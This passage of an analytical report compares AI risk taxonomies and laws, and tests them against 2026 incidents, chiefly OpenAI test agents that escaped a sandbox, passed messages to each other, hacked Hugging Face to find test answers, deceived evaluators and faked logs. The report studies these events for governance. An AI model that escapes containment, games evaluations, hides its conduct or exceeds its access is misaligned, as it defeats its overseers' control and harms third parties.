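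The 2026 edition keeps the three factors, though its wording leaves room for others, and has an appendix on grading. None of the three explicitly covers what a system has permission to do. A simple program that can move money might therefore be graded too low, a problem the OCC's tiers for banks avoid. An assessor could correct for this by counting permissions as part of the setting.

A separate appendix, the *Agentic AI risk management framework*, covers agents. It is nine pages long in Chinese, compared with three for the grading principles. TC260 supplemented its general list with one for agents, as OWASP and Singapore had done, but published both in the same document.

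### The reasons given for each edition

Jiang reports that the preface to the 2025 edition attributed the revision to progress "beyond expectation". It mentioned models that reason better and small open-source models that almost anyone can run. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory saw a larger change, from preventing individual risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor, explained the new principle on loss of control in similar terms.

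In the 2026 preface, TC260 says that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". It cites longer plans, longer memory, better use of tools, and products such as phones with built-in agents. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

According to Wen Yuheng, agents and robots have separate headings because the direction of effects has changed. Computers used to record what people did in the physical world, but now an agent's actions start inside a computer and have consequences outside it. This is a sensible reason to pay attention to agents, but it applies less well to the 2024 list, which already had a group for real-world harms.

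Most of these explanations come from sympathetic commentators. Wang wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website, and Wen was speaking to the state broadcaster. Geopolitechs suggests that the regulator has another motive, which is to stay influential through yearly editions now that it has become cautious about new binding laws. The timing is consistent with this, since all three editions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week. The calendar therefore determined when TC260 published, regardless of changes in the technology.

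### What a yearly edition gains and costs

Wen describes the pace as "small, quick steps" in the Chinese text of the interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The entry on unexpected behaviour shows the benefit, since in two years it went from describing a distant possibility to describing a defect that developers should look for. The EU's eight high-risk areas, by comparison, have not changed since 2021.

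But even with a yearly schedule, TC260 addressed agents later than some others did. OWASP published its list for agents nine months before the 2026 edition, and Singapore published its framework eight months before. TC260 could have published its appendix separately as soon as it was ready.

Companies do most of the work of adapting to each new edition. The English text has grown from under 30 pages to about 80. The 2024 edition arranged its safety advice by who should follow it, such as developers, service providers and users, and the 2025 edition rearranged it by stage, from research to everyday use. A company that had assigned each piece of advice to a department had to do so again a year later. The 2026 edition keeps the arrangement by stage, which should make it easier for them to adopt.

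A company that files its incidents under TC260's headings also can't easily compare its records across editions. If it recorded ten cases of "stealing and tampering" in 2024, it would have to reread all ten to place them in the 2026 list. None of the 2026 edition's three appendices maps the old categories to the new ones.

These drawbacks are limited because the framework is voluntary, so nobody breaks the law by using last year's list. They become more serious when TC260 turns the categories into standards. In January 2025, it drafted a plan of the standards needed for the first edition, eight months before the second edition replaced the first. Some of the work still lasted, as Sheehan and Singer note that standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025, and the second edition still called for labelling.

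The drafters also say they want testing to keep up. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the cyberspace institute promises tests whose content and scope change with the technology. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre says China still lacks routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's safeguards. TC260 has listed poisoned data and backdoors as risks since 2024.

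## Events of 2026 classified under earlier schemes

Two months before TC260 published its third edition, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Most of the schemes described so far were published before this incident, so it is a fair test of how they have aged.

### The break-in

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company, which hosts AI models, reported that a system of AI agents had entered part of its network and reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not know whose agents they were and referred to an outside "attacker".

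Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well several models could hack, and had reduced the protections that normally make them refuse. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went looking for them there without any person telling them to.

A fuller account followed on August 26, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main culprit was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The trouble had begun two months before the break-in:

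| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents, though they are supposed to work separately |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 4 to 8 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI's security team makes repairs, and the hacking tests resume |
| July 11 to 13 | The agents carry out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face |
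| July 19 and 20 | An alarm goes off at OpenAI, and investigators connect its agents to the intrusion |

The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

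METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents discovered the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Even so, Scientific American described the damage disclosed in the first weeks as limited.

The OECD's incident monitor, which collects cases from news reports, first classified the event before OpenAI's role was publicly known. Its summaries are machine-written and do not represent the OECD's official views. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated July 20, records harm to property by an unknown attacker. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated July 25, records the same category of harm, though the presumed cause was now OpenAI's own test. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs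 Customer* (2026), adds another victim. Anyone who counts entries would therefore count this incident three times.

### The UN panel and its critics

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, came out on September 21, 2026. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can't reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down.

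The incident only partly meets that definition, because OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for weeks but eventually stopped them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and does not estimate how likely a severe case is.

The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system when it has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to do so. All three conditions were present in the summer of 2026. The agents were trying to cheat, they were good enough at hacking to succeed, and the test environment had a way out. Most of the developers' danger thresholds measure only capability, but Anthropic's 2026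 threshold for misaligned systems comes closer to covering all three conditions because it also includes what an AI system has access to and how well it can pursue and hide its aims.

The panel also found that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents, since a local failure can spread across organisations and borders. It made no recommendations, including on whether governments should rewrite their categories. But OpenAI's account gives a strong reason to assess agents as a group, not only the individual model, because the agents could do far more by sharing discoveries than any of them could alone. A threshold that applies to individual models can lead a developer to test one copy at a time, and the developer could then badly underestimate what hundreds of copies can do.

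In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's classification. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They would treat the case as corporate misconduct and rely on liability law. They also doubt that the failure was unique to agents, and warn against reading the agents' written reasoning as evidence of humanlike intentions.

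Some of the facts support them. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, more than a fifth of the tasks may have been impossible, and testing resumed within days of an outage the agents had caused. The panel itself said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. But a court can hold a company liable for a dangerous product without knowing why it misbehaved, while engineers need to know why in order to prevent a repeat. An incident database could record both classifications, since they serve different purposes.

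### Six schemes applied to one incident

The placements in this table are an original interpretation of six texts, and the organisations that wrote them might disagree.

| Scheme | Best category | Duty for OpenAI | Way of ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | None | None | The unit no longer fits |
| DeepMind's list of language-model risks, 2021 | None; "malicious uses" is nearest | None | A risk has no category |
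| EU AI Act | No risk tier; "loss of control" and "cyber offence" in the Code of Practice | Possibly, under the rules for models | The unit no longer fits, in the tiers |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile, 2024 | Information security | None | A catch-all absorbs too much |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Cybersecurity, plus two research categories | For cybersecurity only | Useful categories were downgraded |
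| China's framework, second edition, 2025 | AI that acquires outside resources, under derivative risks | None | A category is in a place where it is little use |

Canada's questionnaire is for federal departments that make administrative decisions, so it doesn't apply to a company in San Francisco. Even a Canadian department running the same test would not have had to complete it, because a hacking test does not decide anybody's rights or benefits. If the department had filled it in anyway, the link between the test environment and other IT systems would have added only the usual four points.

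DeepMind's list included help with writing code for cyberattacks, but as a malicious use, which requires a malicious person. The Hugging Face case would have fitted that category on July 16, when the company thought it had an outside attacker, but no longer fitted on July 21, although the damage was the same. It doesn't fit "Information hazards" either, because that area covers what a model reveals in its text, and these agents took data from another company's servers. The list deliberately left out abilities that were several years away, and those abilities had arrived five years later.

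The EU AI Act's risk tiers depend mainly on a system's purpose. The purpose here was to measure hacking ability inside a laboratory, which Annex III does not list. The rules for general-purpose models fit much better, and a company that follows the Code of Practice must assess the risks of loss of control and cyber offence. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the EU. OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't cover a research model that was never going on sale. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a smaller part in the break-in. A regulator would also have to decide whether an intrusion with limited damage was a "serious incident".

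The label "Information security" in NIST's profile is accurate, but it would apply equally to a stolen password, a poisoned dataset or a criminal who used a chatbot to write a virus, so a manager could not learn from it why this break-in happened. This one case shows that the category could hide the most important fact, but not that it is overloaded in practice. NIST's April 2024 draft included wording about mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour that would have described the cause, but NIST had removed it.

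OpenAI's own framework had the most relevant categories, but it applied its weakest rules to the ones that fit the incident best. Its cybersecurity category measures an ability that the agents certainly had, but the attached safeguards are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model and misuse by customers, and this incident involved neither. Two research categories describe the incident almost exactly: carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and undermining safeguards. Neither had a High or Critical level, so no safeguard depended on them. OpenAI has promised to rewrite the framework, which may close this gap.

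The second edition of China's framework already mentioned AI that acquires outside resources by itself, and OpenAI's agents did use several accounts on other companies' services. But TC260 expected this to follow a sudden leap in intelligence, whereas OpenAI's agents did it to pass an exam. The third edition's entry on models that break rules to reach a goal is much closer to what happened, though the framework would not have bound OpenAI.

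On the whole, the newer schemes in the table describe the incident better than the older ones, but they do not impose more duties. The closest descriptions are in a company's research categories and in voluntary guidance from another country.

### California's two definitions

OpenAI was also subject to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a law about this kind of danger that took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two relevant definitions.

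A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss has to be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model also has to be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
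- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. California's legislators had accurately described this conduct less than ten months earlier. The incident falls outside their definition only because of the size of the loss.

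A *critical safety incident* is an event that a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, because the known damage is far too small |
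| Loss of control causes death or injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

On the first kind, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's computers. The agents had reached the internet but had not copied themselves onto it.

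The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. California's law makes an exception for deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published the week of OpenAI's first disclosure, described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation the company was running. According to the UN panel, the agents deceived people by cheating an evaluator and trying to hide it. Mission Local reports that they also faked parts of their own activity logs.

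The remaining question is whether the incident showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. A lawyer for the company could argue that agents narrowly focused on one exam are far from causing a billion dollars of damage.

State officials took the second view. Mission Local reports that on August 10, more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their full accounts, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later said that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since officials who receive a report of every failed test may overlook the important ones. But a threshold based on deaths and financial damage also excludes near misses that a regulator could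 learn from before anybody dies. California's law has thus aged in the same way as a computation threshold that misses capable small models, except that it misses incidents.

The state could have learned of the danger through another part of SB 53. The largest developers must assess the risk that models they use internally will circumvent oversight. They send the state a summary of any such assessment, by default every three months, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned agents that message one another.

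The law's update procedure will not fix the reporting threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to obey the law. What those developers have to report depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which legislators would have to change themselves.

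In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 after critics, including eight members of Congress, called its concerns hypothetical. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim and had an interest in being proved right, but SB 1047 did require yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

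### A breach of Medicare

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

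This case is easy to classify under schemes that sort by harm. Unauthorised access to a health insurer's data is a privacy and security matter, and the company and government lists of 2019 had categories for both. The case is harder to place in schemes that sort by use. The EU's Annex III covers systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits, but an agent that enters a benefits portal without authorisation makes no such decision. The incident would probably fall below SB 53's reporting threshold because, as in the Hugging Face case, the known harm was small.

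The more serious failure was the delay of about three months. A privacy officer in Canberra would have known how to classify the breach, but couldn't do so before hearing about it from OpenAI.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, it became public that Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, and had reported them to the US government. The discovery was a surprise, but it did not involve an AI agent disobeying instructions. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

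In this case, researchers wanted the result, nobody broke into anything, and the danger comes from correct knowledge. Several schemes have a related category. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels concern attacks on software and computer systems, and a weakness in a cryptographic method could lead to such attacks. But a company can fix a faulty program with an update, whereas a flaw in a widely used method can affect every program that relies on it, including programs with no mistakes of their own. DeepMind's researchers had an area called "information hazards", but it mostly concerns leaks of private or sensitive information.

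More surprisingly, California's definition of "catastrophic risk" would exclude a $2 billion theft by a criminal gang that used an AI-discovered weakness, if people directed every step. Regardless of the size of the loss, the theft would not qualify because the model would not have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without human oversight or evaded anyone's control.

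The choice of category also affects what people do next. Security researchers normally tell a product's maker about a fault, wait for a repair and then publish, while governments try to keep knowledge about weapons secret indefinitely. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. None of the schemes discussed so far has a category that would settle this disagreement.

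### Risks that people named and did not act on

A defender of the older schemes could say that better categories would have made little difference to the Hugging Face incident, because people had already named the risk but had not acted on it. Much evidence supports this. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking in 2016, and OpenAI cites an example from about that time, in which an agent in a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that it has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the incident to indicators in an existing loss-of-control framework, including "unauthorized resource acquisition".

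The events inside OpenAI are even better evidence. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. The problem could be seen in May without a new taxonomy, but the information had to reach someone with the authority to stop the tests.

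The way OpenAI classified the July outage may have contributed to the failure of its response. OpenAI opened the outage as a security incident, and its security team responded in the usual way, by blocking a known route, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the affected service. The tests then resumed with the same models, which soon found another way out. If OpenAI had also recorded the outage as a case of models undermining their safeguards, the people who study models' goals might have asked to see it first. This is only a plausible guess, because OpenAI says it is still reviewing how the response went wrong.

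Outside investigators can't settle the matter either. Mission Local reports that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, examined activity from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or repaired its security. The period they examined began a month after the first warning.

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) listed "loss-of-control incidents" among once-hypothetical risks that had become concrete. Microsoft proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release. Such a rule would have applied to many of OpenAI's products, but not to the model that led the break-in, because it was never going to be released.

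## Which categories lasted: evidence from comparing taxonomies

A single incident can expose a gap in a scheme, but only a comparison of many schemes can show which categories most writers keep and which they leave out. The largest such comparison so far is MIT's AI Risk Repository. Smaller studies have tested how well older categories fit AI agents and whether two people classify the same case the same way.

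### How MIT collected 1,725 risks

In April 2024, the MIT team searched academic databases for documents that sort AI risks into groups. This search, the references in relevant papers and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records, according to *The AI risk repository*. Two researchers screened 7,945 of them, using a program that learned from their decisions and showed the most likely candidates first. The team examined 91 documents in full and kept 43. They left out documents not in English and schemes that covered only one industry, place or kind of risk.

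By December 2025, people had recommended another 122 documents, and the team had accepted 31. The growth figures come from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025):

| Version | Date | Frameworks | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | Over 1,600 |
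| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | Over 1,700 |

These totals measure how much people have written about AI risk, not how many separate dangers exist, because many entries describe the same danger in different words.

To sort the entries by harm, the team started with the 2022 version of DeepMind's list of language-model risks. They tried to place 100 risks in it, changed the list where something didn't fit, and repeated this with another 100 and then the remaining 577. The list had no suitable place for technical failures, attacks on AI systems or races between developers, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. One draft had a separate subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, but the final version puts them with other weapons. In the last round, the team separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI with dangerous abilities.

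The 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, followed in 2025. It covers agents that collude, compete in harmful ways or fail to coordinate. In one example, driving models had learned either American or Indian customs for making way for emergency vehicles. They blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all were trying to clear a path. The OpenAI agents that shared messages before the Hugging Face break-in would also belong in this subdomain.

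### What 74 frameworks cover

The team counted the frameworks that mention each domain:

| Domain | Share of frameworks | Most covered subdomain | Least covered subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) | AI welfare and rights (3%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Inequality and worse jobs (44%) | Competitive dynamics (21%) |
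| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%) | Fraud and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination (63%) | Unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy (56%) | Attacks on AI systems (34%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency (34%) | Overreliance (33%) |
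| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information (37%) | Damage to shared sources of information (16%) |

The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

The top domain has the widest coverage partly because it is so broad. Its 78% includes papers about software that makes mistakes as well as papers about machines that seize power. Unfair discrimination is the most widely covered single subdomain.

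The figures are weak evidence about change over time, because only five of the 74 frameworks date from before 2021. The team coded three of those five as mentioning AI that pursues its own goals, and only one as mentioning discrimination. But PwC and the Alan Turing Institute both listed bias in 2019, in documents that aren't in the repository, so the low count doesn't mean that discrimination was added late.

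The 7% figure for multi-agent risks may be too low. It represents five frameworks, all from 2024 or 2025. In 2023, Critch and Russell described the 2010 flash crash, a clear case of harm from interacting programs, but the repository doesn't count their paper under multi-agent risks. The team coded it before that subdomain existed.

Cyberattacks were a common category in older schemes, but those schemes handled the Hugging Face break-in badly, partly because most of their writers had pictured a different kind of event. The evidence comes from MIT's second taxonomy, which developed from Yampolskiy's grid of causes. Across the whole repository, framework writers blamed AI systems for 42% of risks and people for 38%. In the subdomain covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, they blamed people for 76% and AI for 14%. They placed 3% of the risks in that subdomain before deployment, which the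 MIT team takes to mean before end users have the product. At Hugging Face, AI agents attacked without instructions, and the main model was one that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What governments write about

The MIT AI Risk Repository team also used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The model judged how well each document covered MIT's subdomains. The table compares the five most covered and five least covered with their shares in the 74 frameworks:

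| Subdomain | Share of frameworks | Place in AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Top five |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | Top five |
| Attacks on AI systems | 34% | Top five |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | Top five |
| Governance failure | 27% | Top five |
| Concentration of power | 41% | Bottom five |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Bottom five |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | Bottom five |
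| Multi-agent risks | 7% | Bottom five |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Bottom five |

Both sources give robustness and privacy a lot of attention, and both nearly ignore multi-agent risks and AI welfare. They differ most on social and economic harms. MIT's team suggests that officials may write more about risks they already have legal or technical tools to address. Some of the missing subjects may also be in energy, employment or competition laws that people wouldn't classify as AI laws.

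The high ranking of "governance failure" is doubtful because the team found that the language model gave too much credit to documents that use governance language, as almost any law on AI does. The collection also consists mostly of US federal documents in English, and many of the documents it contains are only proposals. It can't show what regulators in Brussels or Beijing consider important, and both had included loss of control in official documents by 2025.

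### 8,356 imagined accidents at work

Coverage figures can't show whether an old category still fits, because two frameworks may use the same word for different events. La Malfa and colleagues began with risks from agents and then looked for categories to put them in.

The researchers selected 2,078 computer-based tasks, spanning 209 jobs, from a US government database of work tasks. For each task, they prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to describe up to five ways an AI agent might cause harm, considering the technology, the people working with it, and the wider effects on organisations and society. This produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own line of work, giving an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5.

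The researchers added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents. They then tried to classify everything using a 2025 taxonomy for generative AI by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, and created new categories for whatever didn't fit. The older taxonomy had 12 categories and theirs has 15.

The largest category is "erroneous actions", with 30.6% of the generated scenarios. "Capability erosion", in which people lose skills or stop checking the agent's work, accounts for another 21.3%. In 97% of the capability erosion scenarios, the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. This is a problem for schemes that relied on human involvement to make a system safer, such as Singapore's first framework.

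These percentages describe scenarios that one language model generated, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating them as accident rates. The model produced no scenarios for geopolitical and security risks, so the researchers had to build that category from real incidents. Only eight scenarios involved manipulation by the agent, although OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their evaluators in the summer of 2026.

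### Matching the new categories to ten older schemes

La Malfa and colleagues then made a crosswalk, a table that matches one scheme's categories to another's. They compared their 15 categories with ten earlier classifications, including the Turing Institute's guide, Critch and Russell's tree and MIT's repository, and judged each match full, partial or absent.

| Category in the new taxonomy | Full matches out of ten |
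|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 9 |
| Physical risks | 7 |
| Risks to the functioning of society | 7 |
| Psychological and social risks | 6 |
| Erroneous actions | 2 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 2 |
| Operational failures | 0 |
| Strategic failures | 0 |

The result for erroneous actions is weaker evidence than it looks that older schemes missed the risks of agents. In 82% of the category's scenarios, an agent misreads something or gives bad advice. In most of the category's scenarios, a person then acts on the mistake. A hospital's risk register from 2018 could have recorded many of these as wrong diagnoses. The older schemes often had a category that partly matched, usually some form of model inaccuracy, and the new category is partly a more precise name for it.

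None of the ten schemes fully covered operational failures, which interrupt an organisation's work, and eight omitted them. For example, an agent that inspects products might try to maximise the number of defects it finds, reject every item and stop the production line. Many of the schemes concentrate on harm to individuals and society, so the gap partly reflects their purpose. Bank supervisors had already listed financial loss and poor business decisions among the consequences of bad models in 2011, but the comparison did not include their guidance.

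Manipulation by the AI itself is a better example of a gap. The other eight schemes either treated deception as something people do with AI or left it out. One of them, AIR 2024 by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, combined government rules from the United States, the EU and China with the policies of 16 AI developers. The MIT AI Risk Repository team notes that it has more than 300 categories. A list drawn from existing rules can be that detailed and still miss a risk that no rule covers yet.

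The two schemes with a full match for manipulation are a 2025 report on multi-agent risks and MIT's repository, which covers AI of every kind. La Malfa and colleagues say both were built specifically for agents, but only the report was. A general scheme can therefore include this risk if its editors keep adding to it.

### Why wide coverage is weak evidence of correctness

Some AI risk taxonomies draw on others, so they can share categories and omissions. MIT's 74 frameworks include three versions of DeepMind's list, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, each counted separately. The MIT repository's own domains come from the 2022 version. La Malfa and colleagues' ten schemes include MIT's, which drew on at least five of the other nine. The nine full matches for discrimination are therefore not independent.

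The writers also had similar technology to consider. Almost all of the documents appeared after 2020, and among the frameworks that named a type of AI, large language models and generative AI were the most common. The writers could easily have failed to anticipate the same later developments.

MIT's repository doesn't record likelihood or severity, so even independent agreement among frameworks wouldn't show how often a harm happens or how bad it is. Misinformation has the lowest coverage of the seven domains, but Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation together made up the largest share of recorded incidents. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though few frameworks mention multi-agent risks.

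Wide coverage shows that many people recognise a category and can probably discuss it without a long explanation. That helps a regulator who needs companies to understand a form, but it is poor evidence that the form covers the right things.

### Twenty-six workers and one crowded category

A category can also cover many risks and still do little to help someone classify one. La Malfa and colleagues tested this with 26 people who used AI every day and worked in software, data science, design, health care or finance. Each participant classified five risks from workplace agents, some imagined and some real, under three taxonomies with neutral names: the researchers' own, Li and colleagues' list for generative AI, and MIT's domains. Participants could also answer "no good fit".

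In this test, 52% of the answers under MIT's taxonomy went to its system safety domain. A family doctor illustrated the problem with a case in which an agent prescribed the wrong medicine. MIT's category emphasised the technical failure, while the new taxonomy captured the danger to the patient.

That domain was already the largest, with 26% of the risks in MIT's repository, and agents made it larger. But the workers chose among seven broad domains. The version they used had 23 subdomains, though not the later one for multi-agent risks, so a company that recorded subdomains would lose less information. The choice of cases may also have favoured the researchers' own taxonomy.

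The new taxonomy's advantage over the list for generative AI was modest. Workers rated it 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 5.46 for the older list. They preferred it in 54 comparisons, preferred the older list in 30, and had no preference in 46. The researchers report a 64% preference for the new taxonomy, but this excludes ties, and the figure is 42% when they are included. For these cases, the list written for generative AI was therefore nearly as easy to apply to agents as the one written for them.

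### Categories that come from real incidents

Some researchers build their categories from past events. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents. They sorted each one by the type of harm, how it came about and who suffered it, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository team's summary.

According to MIT's coding, this method has missed some kinds of risk. Li and colleagues' taxonomy covers 15 of the 24 subdomains, including all of those for discrimination, misinformation and misuse, but omits dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks and AI that pursues its own goals. A 2024 taxonomy from MITRE, a US research organisation, drew on 135 chatbot incidents. It covers only six subdomains and omits the same three risks.

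Incidents are good evidence that a familiar category still matters. People continue to report cases of discrimination and false information, so those categories haven't survived merely because writers copy old lists. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence against a new category, because slow harms such as a gradual loss of skill may never make the news. Li and colleagues also published their taxonomy a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it couldn't take that incident into account.

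The number of incidents depends on how a database defines an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that some databases count potential harm while others require actual harm, and that there is no agreed rule for whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. A category can appear to grow because an editor has changed one of these rules.

### How consistently people choose a category

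MIT's team had one person code each risk and hasn't tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. Several other studies have measured agreement, though on different questions.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The researchers compared how different people classified 150 of them, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the way the system had failed. This makes sense because news reports usually describe what happened to the child, while the company may be the only one that knows the technical cause.

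A small trial in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) had the opposite result. Three researchers classified five security incidents and disagreed most about harm. Two of them had much less background in the subject than the third, so the result may reflect a need for training more than a flaw in harm categories. Training doesn't entirely remove disagreement. CSET designed its harm taxonomy partly to reduce differences in how people apply it, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still lists those differences as a challenge.

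*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies what organisations did after an incident, and each case could have several labels. The overlap between two people's labels was 0.66, measured as the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose. A language model's labels overlapped more with each person's (0.76 and 0.81). Using a model may therefore make sorting cheaper and more consistent, but consistent labels can make it harder to notice that a category is badly defined.

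Rao and colleagues' work shows where such boundaries cause disagreement. Their language model's classifications matched those of MIT's team for 83% of the risks in the repository. Many of the mismatches involved misuse, misinformation or system safety, and when the researchers inspected them, they often thought both answers were reasonable. One entry described someone using an ideal system for a purpose its creators never intended. MIT had filed it under system safety, while the model classified it as misuse.

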